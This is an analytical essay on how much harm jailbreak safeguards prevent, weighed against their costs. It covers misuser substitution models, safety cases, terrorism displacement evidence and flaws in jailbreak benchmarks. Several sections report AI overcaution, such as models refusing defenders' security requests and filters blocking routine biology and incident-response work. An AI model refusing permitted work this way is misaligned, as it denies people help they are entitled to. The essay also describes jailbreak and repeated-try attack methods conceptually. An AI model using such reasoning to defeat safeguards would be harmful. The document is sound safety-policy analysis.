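We can estimate how much harm a more costly jailbreak prevents by working out what each misuser would do in response and adding up the results.

### Three options

A misuser can use the model, use the best substitute or give up. The value of the first option to the misuser is roughly:

value of using the model = (chance of success × value of success) − jailbreak cost − expected penalty

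The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss if caught. For example, a 3 per cent chance of losing $3,000 is an expected penalty of $90. The substitute's value is calculated the same way as the jailbreak's, using its own chance of success, costs and penalty. Giving up is worth zero. The misuser picks whichever option seems most valuable.

The table applies this to three invented misusers, when a jailbreak costs $10.

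| | Prankster | Fraudster | Expert thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × value of success | 50% × $40 = $20 | 50% × $2,000 = $1,000 | 40% × $1 million = $400,000 |
| Jailbreak cost | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Expected penalty | $2 | $90 | $10,000 |
| Value of using the model | $8 | $900 | $389,990 |
| Value of the best substitute | −$3 | $700 | $300,000 |
| Jailbreak cost at which they stop using the model | $18 | $210 | $90,000 |

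If the developer raises the jailbreak cost to $1,000, the prankster gives up, the fraudster switches to the substitute, and the thief pays. Raising it further to $50,000 wouldn't change what any of them does, because the cost has already passed the fraudster's limit and is still far below the thief's.

How much harm a more costly jailbreak prevents also depends on whether misusers pay once or repeatedly. A gang that has spent $1,000 on a jailbreak has no reason to send fewer scam messages with it, since the money is gone either way. If the gang has to pay again for every batch of messages, it will skip the least profitable batches.

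Misusers choose according to what they gain, but the benefit of a safeguard depends on the harm they do to other people:

harm prevented = the sum, over everyone who changes course, of (harm through the model − harm through what they do instead)

If a misuser gives up, the total harm prevented increases by all the harm they would have done. If they complete the jailbreak anyway, the total doesn't change. If they switch to another method, the total changes by the harm they would have done with the model minus the harm they do with the substitute, which is negative if the substitute is more harmful.

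### A thousand misusers

In an invented example with 1,000 misusers, each casual misuser does one unit of harm, each criminal does 20 and each expert does 500. The developer then makes jailbreaks much harder to carry out.

| Group | Number | Harm before | What they do after the change | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 900 | 900 | 80% quit; 20% switch and do half as much harm | 90 |
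| Criminals | 90 | 1,800 | 10% quit; 60% switch and do 70% as much harm; 30% pay | 1,296 |
| Experts | 10 | 5,000 | They lose nothing | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7,700 | 729 people quit | 6,386 |

About 73 per cent of the misusers stop, but harm falls by only 17 per cent. The ten experts were doing 65 per cent of the harm, and the change didn't affect them. If the developer reported only the share of misusers who stopped, the figure would be true but would make the change seem much more effective at reducing harm than it was.

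The experts might lose nothing for either of two reasons. The new jailbreak may still be easy for them, in which case making it much harder might eventually drive them away. Or they may have a substitute that is just as good, in which case no amount of added difficulty would help. A developer that sees experts still using its model can't rule out either reason, because even experts with an equally good substitute don't need to switch while the model is easy enough to jailbreak.

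Now suppose the jailbreak cost is high enough to make all ten experts switch, and that their substitute halves the harm they can do. Total harm then falls by about 50 per cent, to 3,886. Both conditions are necessary, because experts who don't switch, or who switch to an equally good substitute, can do as much harm as before.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

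| Change | Harm prevented | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,314 | 17% |
| All the casual misusers quit | 1,404 | 18% |
| The criminals who paid quit instead | 1,854 | 24% |
| Anyone who switches does as much harm as before | 900 | 12% |
| One expert quits | 1,814 | 24% |
| All the experts switch and do half as much harm | 3,814 | 50% |
| Each expert does 50 units of harm, not 500 | 1,314 | 41% |
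| Each expert does 5,000 units of harm | 1,314 | 2% |

The result depends most on the share of the harm that experts do. Changing this assumption moves the result from 2 to 41 per cent, even though every misuser behaves as before. The quality of the experts' substitute matters second most. The share of casual misusers who quit is probably the easiest of these figures to estimate from a developer's logs, but it makes very little difference. Persuading the last 180 of them to quit would prevent 90 units of harm, compared with 500 for a single expert.

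These results depend on the kind of crime. The example fits break-ins at large companies better than it fits sexual images of real people. For those images, a safeguard that stops 73 per cent of misusers might prevent close to 73 per cent of the harm.

The benefit also shrinks as substitutes improve. If open-weight models catch up, so that everyone who switches does as much harm as before, the safeguard prevents 900 units of harm instead of 1,314. Some people who had quit might also return to crime once a good substitute became available. Testers who attacked the leading model would not detect this loss, because its safeguards would not have weakened.

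### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

All the numbers above are invented. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might get better ones. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper is for a hypothetical developer and focuses on novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

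Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a novice might make. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many each tester has succeeded with as the hours go by. Testers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

Account bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer instead adds time to a tester's record whenever it would have banned their account. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

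The developer then estimates risk as:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by making each attempt take longer, so that more novices give up before they finish. Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, and that those who see it through have a 10 per cent chance of success. These figures are invented too:

| | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes per year |
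|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 120 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5 | 0.5 |

The safeguards add 60 days of work and reduce the additional successes the assistant causes from 3.7 a year to 0.2. Multiplying the additional successes by the damage per success gives the additional harm, which the developer can compare with a limit it set in advance.

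Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, so a developer that could fix the problem within one month would be in time. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fraudulent letter, which takes five minutes to write. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method is hard to use when someone can do significant harm with only a few requests.

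Their formula also assumes that novices keep using the assistant however long it takes to get past the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards added 150 days instead of 60, so that an attempt took 180 days and only one novice in 100 persisted. The formula would give 0.1 successes a year, fewer than if the assistant didn't exist. But novices would stop using the assistant and do the work in 120 days without it, so the figure couldn't fall much below 0.3. The three-option calculation avoids this mistake by comparing the substitute with the model. The substitute should also include open-weight models, which might let novices finish in much less than 120 days.

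The inputs would come from three places. Tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities would show how much it speeds up the work, and the testers' results would show how much the safeguards slow it down. A survey of experts would provide estimates of how many people make an attempt, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Clymer and colleagues didn't measure any of these inputs for a real AI model, and describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

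The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If ten novices in the example persisted for 90 days instead of five, the assistant would cause 0.7 additional successes a year instead of 0.2, even though the testers' results would be the same. More hours of testing can't reduce this uncertainty. Evidence about how long real misusers persist might, but it is scarce.

The UK AI Security Institute summarises the work in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and presents it as one of several ways to connect test results with decisions about releasing a model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* similarly divides the risk from self-spreading, data-destroying software into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and uses a small survey of experts.

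### The cost to legitimate users

Stronger safeguards also block people who mean no harm. We can subtract this cost from the benefit:

net benefit = harm prevented − (legitimate requests blocked × average cost of a block)

Suppose we value each unit of harm in the example of 1,000 misusers at $100, so the safeguard prevents $131,400 of harm. If the service has a million legitimate users and the safeguard wrongly blocks 5 per cent of them once, that makes 50,000 blocks. If each block wastes $1 of the user's time, the total cost is $50,000 and the safeguard is worthwhile, but at $3 each the total is $150,000 and the safeguard does more harm than good. Because legitimate users far outnumber misusers, small nuisances to a fraction of them can outweigh the benefit.

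Some safeguards block many harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted how many of 100 harmless requests a model failed to answer. With no added safeguard, it refused 8 per cent. A separate model that screened requests raised this to 26 per cent, and an added instruction that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39 per cent.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before people used them at scale. *Anthropic's Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters therefore gets help only with requests in this margin, not with dangerous ones.

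Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filters affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but some users ran into them constantly. Anthropic argues that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. This defence is reasonable because a programmer gains a lot from an earlier release, and a biologist who can't use the new model is no worse off than before.

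When the filters block a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead, so users lose less than they would from a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science falls from 93 to 56 per cent when refusals count as failures. A biologist or chemist might lose that much if no other model answered.

Developers can sometimes block fewer legitimate requests without making jailbreaks easier. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, though it still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If so, the earlier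 filters blocked many people for no benefit.

Reacting to a jailbreak that hardly matters can also do harm. Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everybody until 1 July. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could show how to exploit the one that Fable 5 had exploited.

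If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak gave misusers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so blocking it prevented almost no harm. But legitimate users lost the model for nearly three weeks, and the filter Anthropic added afterwards flags routine programming more often. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what a user can do with existing tools, which is much the same as comparing the model with the best substitute.

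### When the blocked users are defenders

Wrongly blocking security professionals wastes their time and can also allow crimes that their work would have prevented. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 44 per cent of defenders' requests for help making a system more secure and 34 per cent of their requests to analyse malware. The models refused more often when defenders said they had permission.

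This seems to conflict with the hackers' logs that Cisco Talos studied, in which models usually accepted claims of permission. But those logs don't show how often the same requests would have succeeded without the claim. People may also mention permission mostly when their request looks suspicious.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging a request by its technical content, since anyone can claim to have permission. A developer would weigh how much the request could contribute to an attack, and how dangerous that attack would be, against the request's value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

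Blocked defenders have the same three options as misusers, and some switch to another model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude to look for security flaws in his own project. Claude found one and stopped, so he finished the job with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) quotes the head of a security company who thinks refusals are pushing law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models. Some professionals also have reason to switch because they want to keep valuable discoveries on their own computers.

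Developers can also give defenders a less restricted model. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Fable but has fewer safeguards. This helps organisations that can apply and pass the checks, but probably does less for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software.

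### Whom does restriction delay?

Both attackers and defenders look for substitutes, so it matters who finds them first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a developer deciding whether to restrict access to a model or release its weights. Restriction delays only people who lack an adequate substitute, so the reasoning also applies, less exactly, to a safeguard that keeps some people from using a hosted model.

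In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, written λ (lambda). The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey also applies a discount rate, ρ (rho), so that a month of access soon counts for more than a month later on. The advantage that restriction gives attackers over defenders is:

attackers' access advantage = (1/ρ) × [λ<sub>A</sub>/(λ<sub>A</sub> + ρ) − λ<sub>D</sub>/(λ<sub>D</sub> + ρ)]

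Here A stands for sophisticated attackers and D for defenders. The advantage is positive exactly when λ<sub>A</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>, that is, when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

In Commey's main numerical case, λ<sub>A</sub> is 0.95, λ<sub>D</sub> is 0.70 and ρ is 0.35. Attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. The formula gives 2.09 − 1.90, or about 0.18 years, so under restriction attackers get roughly two more months of discounted access than defenders.

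Restricting the model can still be a better policy than releasing it to everyone if there are many opportunistic misusers and they do serious harm. After one year of restriction, about 61 per cent of the sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute anyway, so release helps only the other 39 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. But release helps almost all opportunistic misusers, because they would hardly ever find a substitute on their own.

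The result also reverses if defenders are quicker than attackers. If λ<sub>A</sub> is 0.2, λ<sub>D</sub> is 1.5 and the model is equally useful to both, release would increase attackers' expected capability after a year by 3.7 times as much as defenders'.

A developer can also give selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute. In a case Commey gives, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so the defenders have about an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, however long the developer withholds the model from everyone else. Helping defenders install their fixes faster would improve that chance much more than announcing a longer head start.

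The formula makes the strong assumption that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, so somebody who has searched for a year is no more likely to find one next month than somebody who has just started. A constant rate fits theft or a lucky purchase better than it fits open-weight models, which have followed closed ones fairly regularly. The formula also makes the strong assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, both groups could download it on the same day, and neither gained an advantage unless it could put the model to use sooner.

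Access is also all or nothing in the model, whereas many real substitutes are merely worse, and Commey chose the numbers for illustration. When Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, restricted access was best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent with a wider one, so it is not the probability that restriction is right. The comparison is more useful for showing how the answer depends on the harm done by opportunistic misuse. Restricted access was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations where that harm was lowest and in 38 per cent where it was highest.

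A case from July 2026 shows how safeguards can hinder defenders responding to an attack. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, the hosted models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Nobody has reported how long the refusals delayed them, and another company might not have had the hardware or expertise to switch.

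In the example of 1,000 misusers, the safeguard prevented 1,314 units of harm, all of it by casual misusers and criminals. If it also hindered defenders so much that the experts did 10 per cent more harm, that would add 500 units and cancel 38 per cent of the benefit. If the experts did about 26 per cent more harm, the safeguard would prevent no harm overall, even though it drove away 729 of the 1,000 misusers.

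## Does the reasoning hold for terrorism and mass-casualty weapons?

Most of the evidence so far comes from burglary, car theft, fraud and attacks on websites, which are common crimes that each do limited harm. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon would be rare and could kill thousands of people. A safeguard that stopped 73 per cent of offenders would be very successful against burglary, but it might not prevent a catastrophe if the offenders were trying to start an epidemic.

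Critics can also doubt that opportunity theories describe such people. A model's refusal or the fear of arrest seems unlikely to deter someone who is ready to die in an attack. Researchers also learned how often crime moves elsewhere by comparing hundreds of cases, but there have been too few mass-casualty attacks for such a comparison. If these objections are right, evidence about burglars and teenage booter customers is a poor guide to the misuse that matters most.

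### Terrorists as practical offenders

Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman applied situational crime prevention to terrorism in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006). They argued that terrorists depend on opportunities just as burglars do. An attack requires a target within reach, a weapon, everyday tools such as vehicles and false papers, and conditions that make all of these easy to get. A government can therefore identify the steps of an attack and block the ones it can, even if it can't change anyone's beliefs.

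Terrorists' choice of weapons supports this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes terrorists as conservative about methods and reports that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point similarly argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. People who choose weapons this way are thinking about effort and risk, however extreme their aims. But they are probably good at finding another practical method when they lose one.

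### Metal detectors and hijackings

Aircraft hijacking is the best-studied example. In February 1973, American airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) cites William Landes's estimate that without mandatory screening and a higher chance of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings from 1973 to 1976 in addition to the 11 that happened.

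Dugan and colleagues wanted to know whether terrorists had responded too. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings from around the world, with especially complete information on the 828 before 1986. They used the number of days between attempts to estimate how each new policy changed the rate of attempts. The table converts their results for the 1973 measures into percentages.

| Hijackings | Attempts | Change in the rate of new attempts | 95% range |
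|---|---|---|---|
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| Without a terrorist aim | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| With a terrorist aim | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. However, their best estimate for terrorists is a fall of nearly half. That estimate isn't statistically significant, partly because there were so few attempts, and they acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is only weak evidence. Terrorists may have responded almost as strongly as everyone else, or not at all. Other measures also took effect in early 1973, so the detectors may not explain the whole effect.

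A study that counts only hijackings can't detect terrorists who switched to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), looked for such switches in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model let the number of attacks of each type depend on earlier numbers of every type, and they used it to estimate the effects of six policies. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch from hijackings to other complex attacks as one for one.

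That is far more displacement than most studies of burglary found. But it doesn't contradict Landes, because most hijackers weren't terrorists. Only five of the terrorist hijackings that Dugan and colleagues analysed began at American airports. A hijacker who just wanted to get to Cuba had no reason to switch to assassination when the detectors were introduced. The detectors therefore probably prevented a lot of ordinary hijacking while moving much of the terrorists' activity elsewhere.

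This evidence is old and sparse. A systematic review of counter-terrorism measures, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations. Counting attacks can also be misleading. Enders shows in *Terrorism*, a survey of the research, that terrorist incidents began to decline in nearly every region in the early to mid-1990s, while the typical incident became more severe.

### Moving to a less deadly weapon

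If terrorists do switch methods, the number of deaths depends on what they switch to. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people with a biological weapon, which is 1,000 expected deaths. A safeguard makes the group plant a bomb instead, with a 50 per cent chance of killing 20 people, which is 10 expected deaths. Displacement is total, since the group still carries out an attack, but expected deaths fall by 99 per cent.

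The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a switch of this kind. After trying and failing to produce biological weapons, it turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A successful biological attack could have killed many more.

Safeguards against conventional attacks can't rely on this effect, because a terrorist who can't get one plan for a bombing can usually find another. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that in November the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans for mass-casualty bombings. A viable plan is only one step in the script, and terrorists planned bombings long before chatbots existed.

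Even so, AI may be giving them more than plans. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, Juelich conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said they had begun using AI years ago, and the group now uses it in combat as well as for daily tasks. Former members can describe how a group uses AI but would find it much harder to say how many more people the group has killed as a result.

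An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Conventional attacks are much more likely, but a safeguard against them probably prevents less harm per attempt, because attackers have better alternatives and the worst outcome is less severe.

### Long scripts and scarce skills

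Biological and chemical attacks have long crime scripts. An attacker has to get materials and equipment, make the agent, check that it works, keep it usable and deliver it.

Suppose an attack requires five steps and a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90 per cent, the overall chance is still below 6 per cent. If it raises the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the overall chance is about 17 per cent. A model that helps moderately with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that helps a lot with only one.

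Some of these steps are physical. A model can explain a procedure, but it can't provide a restricted chemical or manual skill, and a supplier can still refuse to sell. Few people have the necessary skills, and very few of those want to kill strangers. A misuser who lacks the skills also has few good substitutes for a leading model. Recruiting an expert is risky, and the bird flu researcher who had to use Anthropic's weaker models got mostly clerical help from them. So safeguards may remove more of the uplift here than they do for fraud, at least until open-weight models can give the same help.

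### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus versions of leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without the usual safety filters.

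Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

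The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner is unlikely to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

These results are reassuring about mid-2025 models, but current models are much more capable. The participants were also mostly undergraduates and had eight weeks, while a terrorist group might have years and a trained biologist. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to assemble without attracting attention.

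Newer models are easier to test on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of such tasks, with ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy and 47 from science or technology. Such a study can show whether a model helps beginners answer questions or analyse data, but not whether they could do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already beat experts on some written biology tests, yet this didn't help many beginners finish the work in the laboratory.

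### How a first major attack might happen

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) studies how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine predictions about the first such attack, meant to be specific enough for events to prove them wrong.

Stephen Casper, one of the authors, says in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. He expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

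This forecast covers many models but excludes the best-protected closed ones. If it is right, making those models even harder to jailbreak wouldn't directly prevent the first major attack. Their safeguards could still be useful, because they may be why the attacker has to use something else, which is possibly less effective for them.

For biology, misusers seem more likely to use an open-weight model than a closed one. Timm and colleagues found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four newest closed models they tested, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

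### How a small chance can dominate the average

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm per success, much as Clymer and colleagues do for novices. Multiplying the first two gives the expected number of successes. The table uses invented figures to compare fraud with a mass-casualty attack.

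| | Fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes per year | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Harm per success | $500 | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $500 million | $10 billion |

A safeguard that halves the fraud prevents $250 million of harm a year. A safeguard that reduces the chance of the attack by a tenth prevents $1 billion of harm a year on average, although in nearly every year it will appear to have prevented nothing.

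Modest uplift can matter a great deal for the same reason. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical laboratory task. If AI made the attack more likely by the same factor, expected harm would rise by $4 billion a year, eight times the total harm from fraud. A trial with 153 participants can't reliably detect an effect of that size.

The first success may also lead to more attempts. Dugan and colleagues cite Holden's research on American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which found that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two further attempts on average, while failed hijackings had no such effect. If terrorists imitate a successful AI-enabled attack in the same way, preventing the first one is worth more than the table suggests.

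Past experience is a poor guide to such small probabilities. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of ten years without one is 99 per cent. If the annual chance is 1 in 100, it is still 90 per cent. Ten years without an attack are therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, even though one is ten times the other. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios so that they can assign probabilities to them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks.

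### When to plan for the worst case

An obvious problem with this argument is that the numbers are guesses. If the annual chance of the attack is 1 in a million, its expected harm is only $10 million, a fiftieth of the harm from fraud. Anyone can therefore argue for or against stricter safeguards by changing the assumed harm or odds by a few orders of magnitude.

But being unsure doesn't justify using the lower figure. Suppose we think 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected harm of $5 billion, still ten times that of fraud. The higher estimate determines the result unless we are very confident it is wrong. This is the best argument for planning for the worst case, and it holds even if nearly everyone who misuses a model is unskilled and gives up easily.

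But it only works if the safeguard changes what the dangerous attacker can do. A government with its own weapons laboratories would do nearly as well without the AI, so in the three-option model, making jailbreaks harder prevents almost none of the harm that government might cause. The attacker to plan for is the one whose expected harm the AI increases most, and that attacker may be far from the most capable. A patient group with some money and one partly trained biologist is a more plausible candidate than a complete beginner or a state.

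The cost of the safeguard still matters. If each wrongly blocked request costs $3, a benefit of $1 billion a year would justify blocking up to 333 million legitimate requests a year. That calculation leaves out delays to vaccines and other medical research, which could lead to deaths.

Preventing one catastrophe can also conflict with preventing another. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the benefits and dangers of openly releasing models that could help people make mass-casualty weapons. Its author worries most about powerful AI systems taking control from humans, so the author's overall view of open models depends largely on how they affect that risk.

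## How should safety benchmarks describe the attacker?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test requests, with rules for judging the answers, that lets researchers compare models. Benchmarks for misuse usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. This rate depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, how many tries they get and what kind of access they have to the model. A threat model is a stated set of these assumptions. Researchers often don't provide one, so a reader can't tell whether a success rate of 5 per cent applies to a bored teenager or a professional gang.

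### Who writes the requests

The requests in most benchmarks come from researchers who have read some usage policies. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarize the policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 harmful requests based on the summary. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's policies to collect 100 requests, just over half of them new. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much.

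Lists like these cover a wide range of misuse, but the requests aren't always sensible. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older set written by a language model, were for bomb-making instructions. Another set included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have.

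Some requests that benchmarks label harmful aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took ten requests that another benchmark listed as forbidden political activity and checked them against OpenAI's policy. One clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The benchmark's creators had reported a success rate of over 80 per cent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that is poor evidence that either model was unsafe.

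The harmful requests researchers write for benchmarks also differ from the ones people make. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam et al., 2026) compared four benchmarks with the harmful requests in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. A model rated how hard each answer would be to carry out, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), and people checked the ratings. The real requests averaged 1.13 in one collection and 1.35 in the other. The benchmark requests were rated about 1.47 times as hard to carry out.

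Models were also better at refusing the hard ones. When Chen and colleagues tested an open-weight model from OpenAI, requests of middling severity succeeded 34 per cent of the time if they were easiest to carry out and never if they were hardest. They think this is the wrong way round, because people are more likely to do the harm that is easy to do. They propose weighting each success:

expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries it out, given the answer

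This is clearly better than counting every success equally, but the chance of harm depends on who is asking. A laboratory procedure is nearly useless to someone who has never held a pipette but routine for a virologist, so a single rating per request can't account for the attacker's skill. A five-point severity scale also can't represent a catastrophe that does millions of times more harm than a fraud, so it would badly underrate biological weapons.

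### How many tries, and with what access

Mazeika and colleagues set each model to give the same answer every time, so asking again made no difference. A real misuser can ask again and may get a different answer. If each try independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in ten tries, about 40 per cent in 50 and about 98 per cent in 392.

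The last of these numbers comes from a study, described by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which researchers gave their own attack 392 tries at each request and an older attack only one. The researchers reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent and concluded that their attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three.

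They also took the requests from a different study and put them, unaltered, to a model that the study had rated as one of the safest. After 50 tries at each request, 83 per cent of the requests had succeeded at least once. The best of the study's 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 per cent on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever jailbreaking may have come from repeated tries.

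Changing the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. On one model, an attack that could collect up to 25 answers per request had a success rate of 64 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for an attack that got only one answer. When both could collect at most five, the first attack's rate fell to 16 per cent and the second's rose to 66 per cent. The researchers also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

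The number of tries a test should allow depends on the attacker it models. A fraudster who needs one letter might try five times before switching to another model, while someone with automated software and a supply of stolen API keys might try thousands of times. Testers can avoid choosing one number by reporting how the success rate rises with the number of tries.

Access matters as much as persistence. Chao and colleagues publish a leaderboard that lists the access each attack needs and the average number of queries it makes. For one model with one defence, that average ranged from 25 to 12.8 million. The attack that made 12.8 million queries also needed the model's parameters, which people attacking a hosted model don't have. The attack that made 25 reused material from earlier successes, so its figure leaves out the work of finding that material. The leaderboard's "threat model" column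 covers only access, not the attacker's skill, money or purpose.

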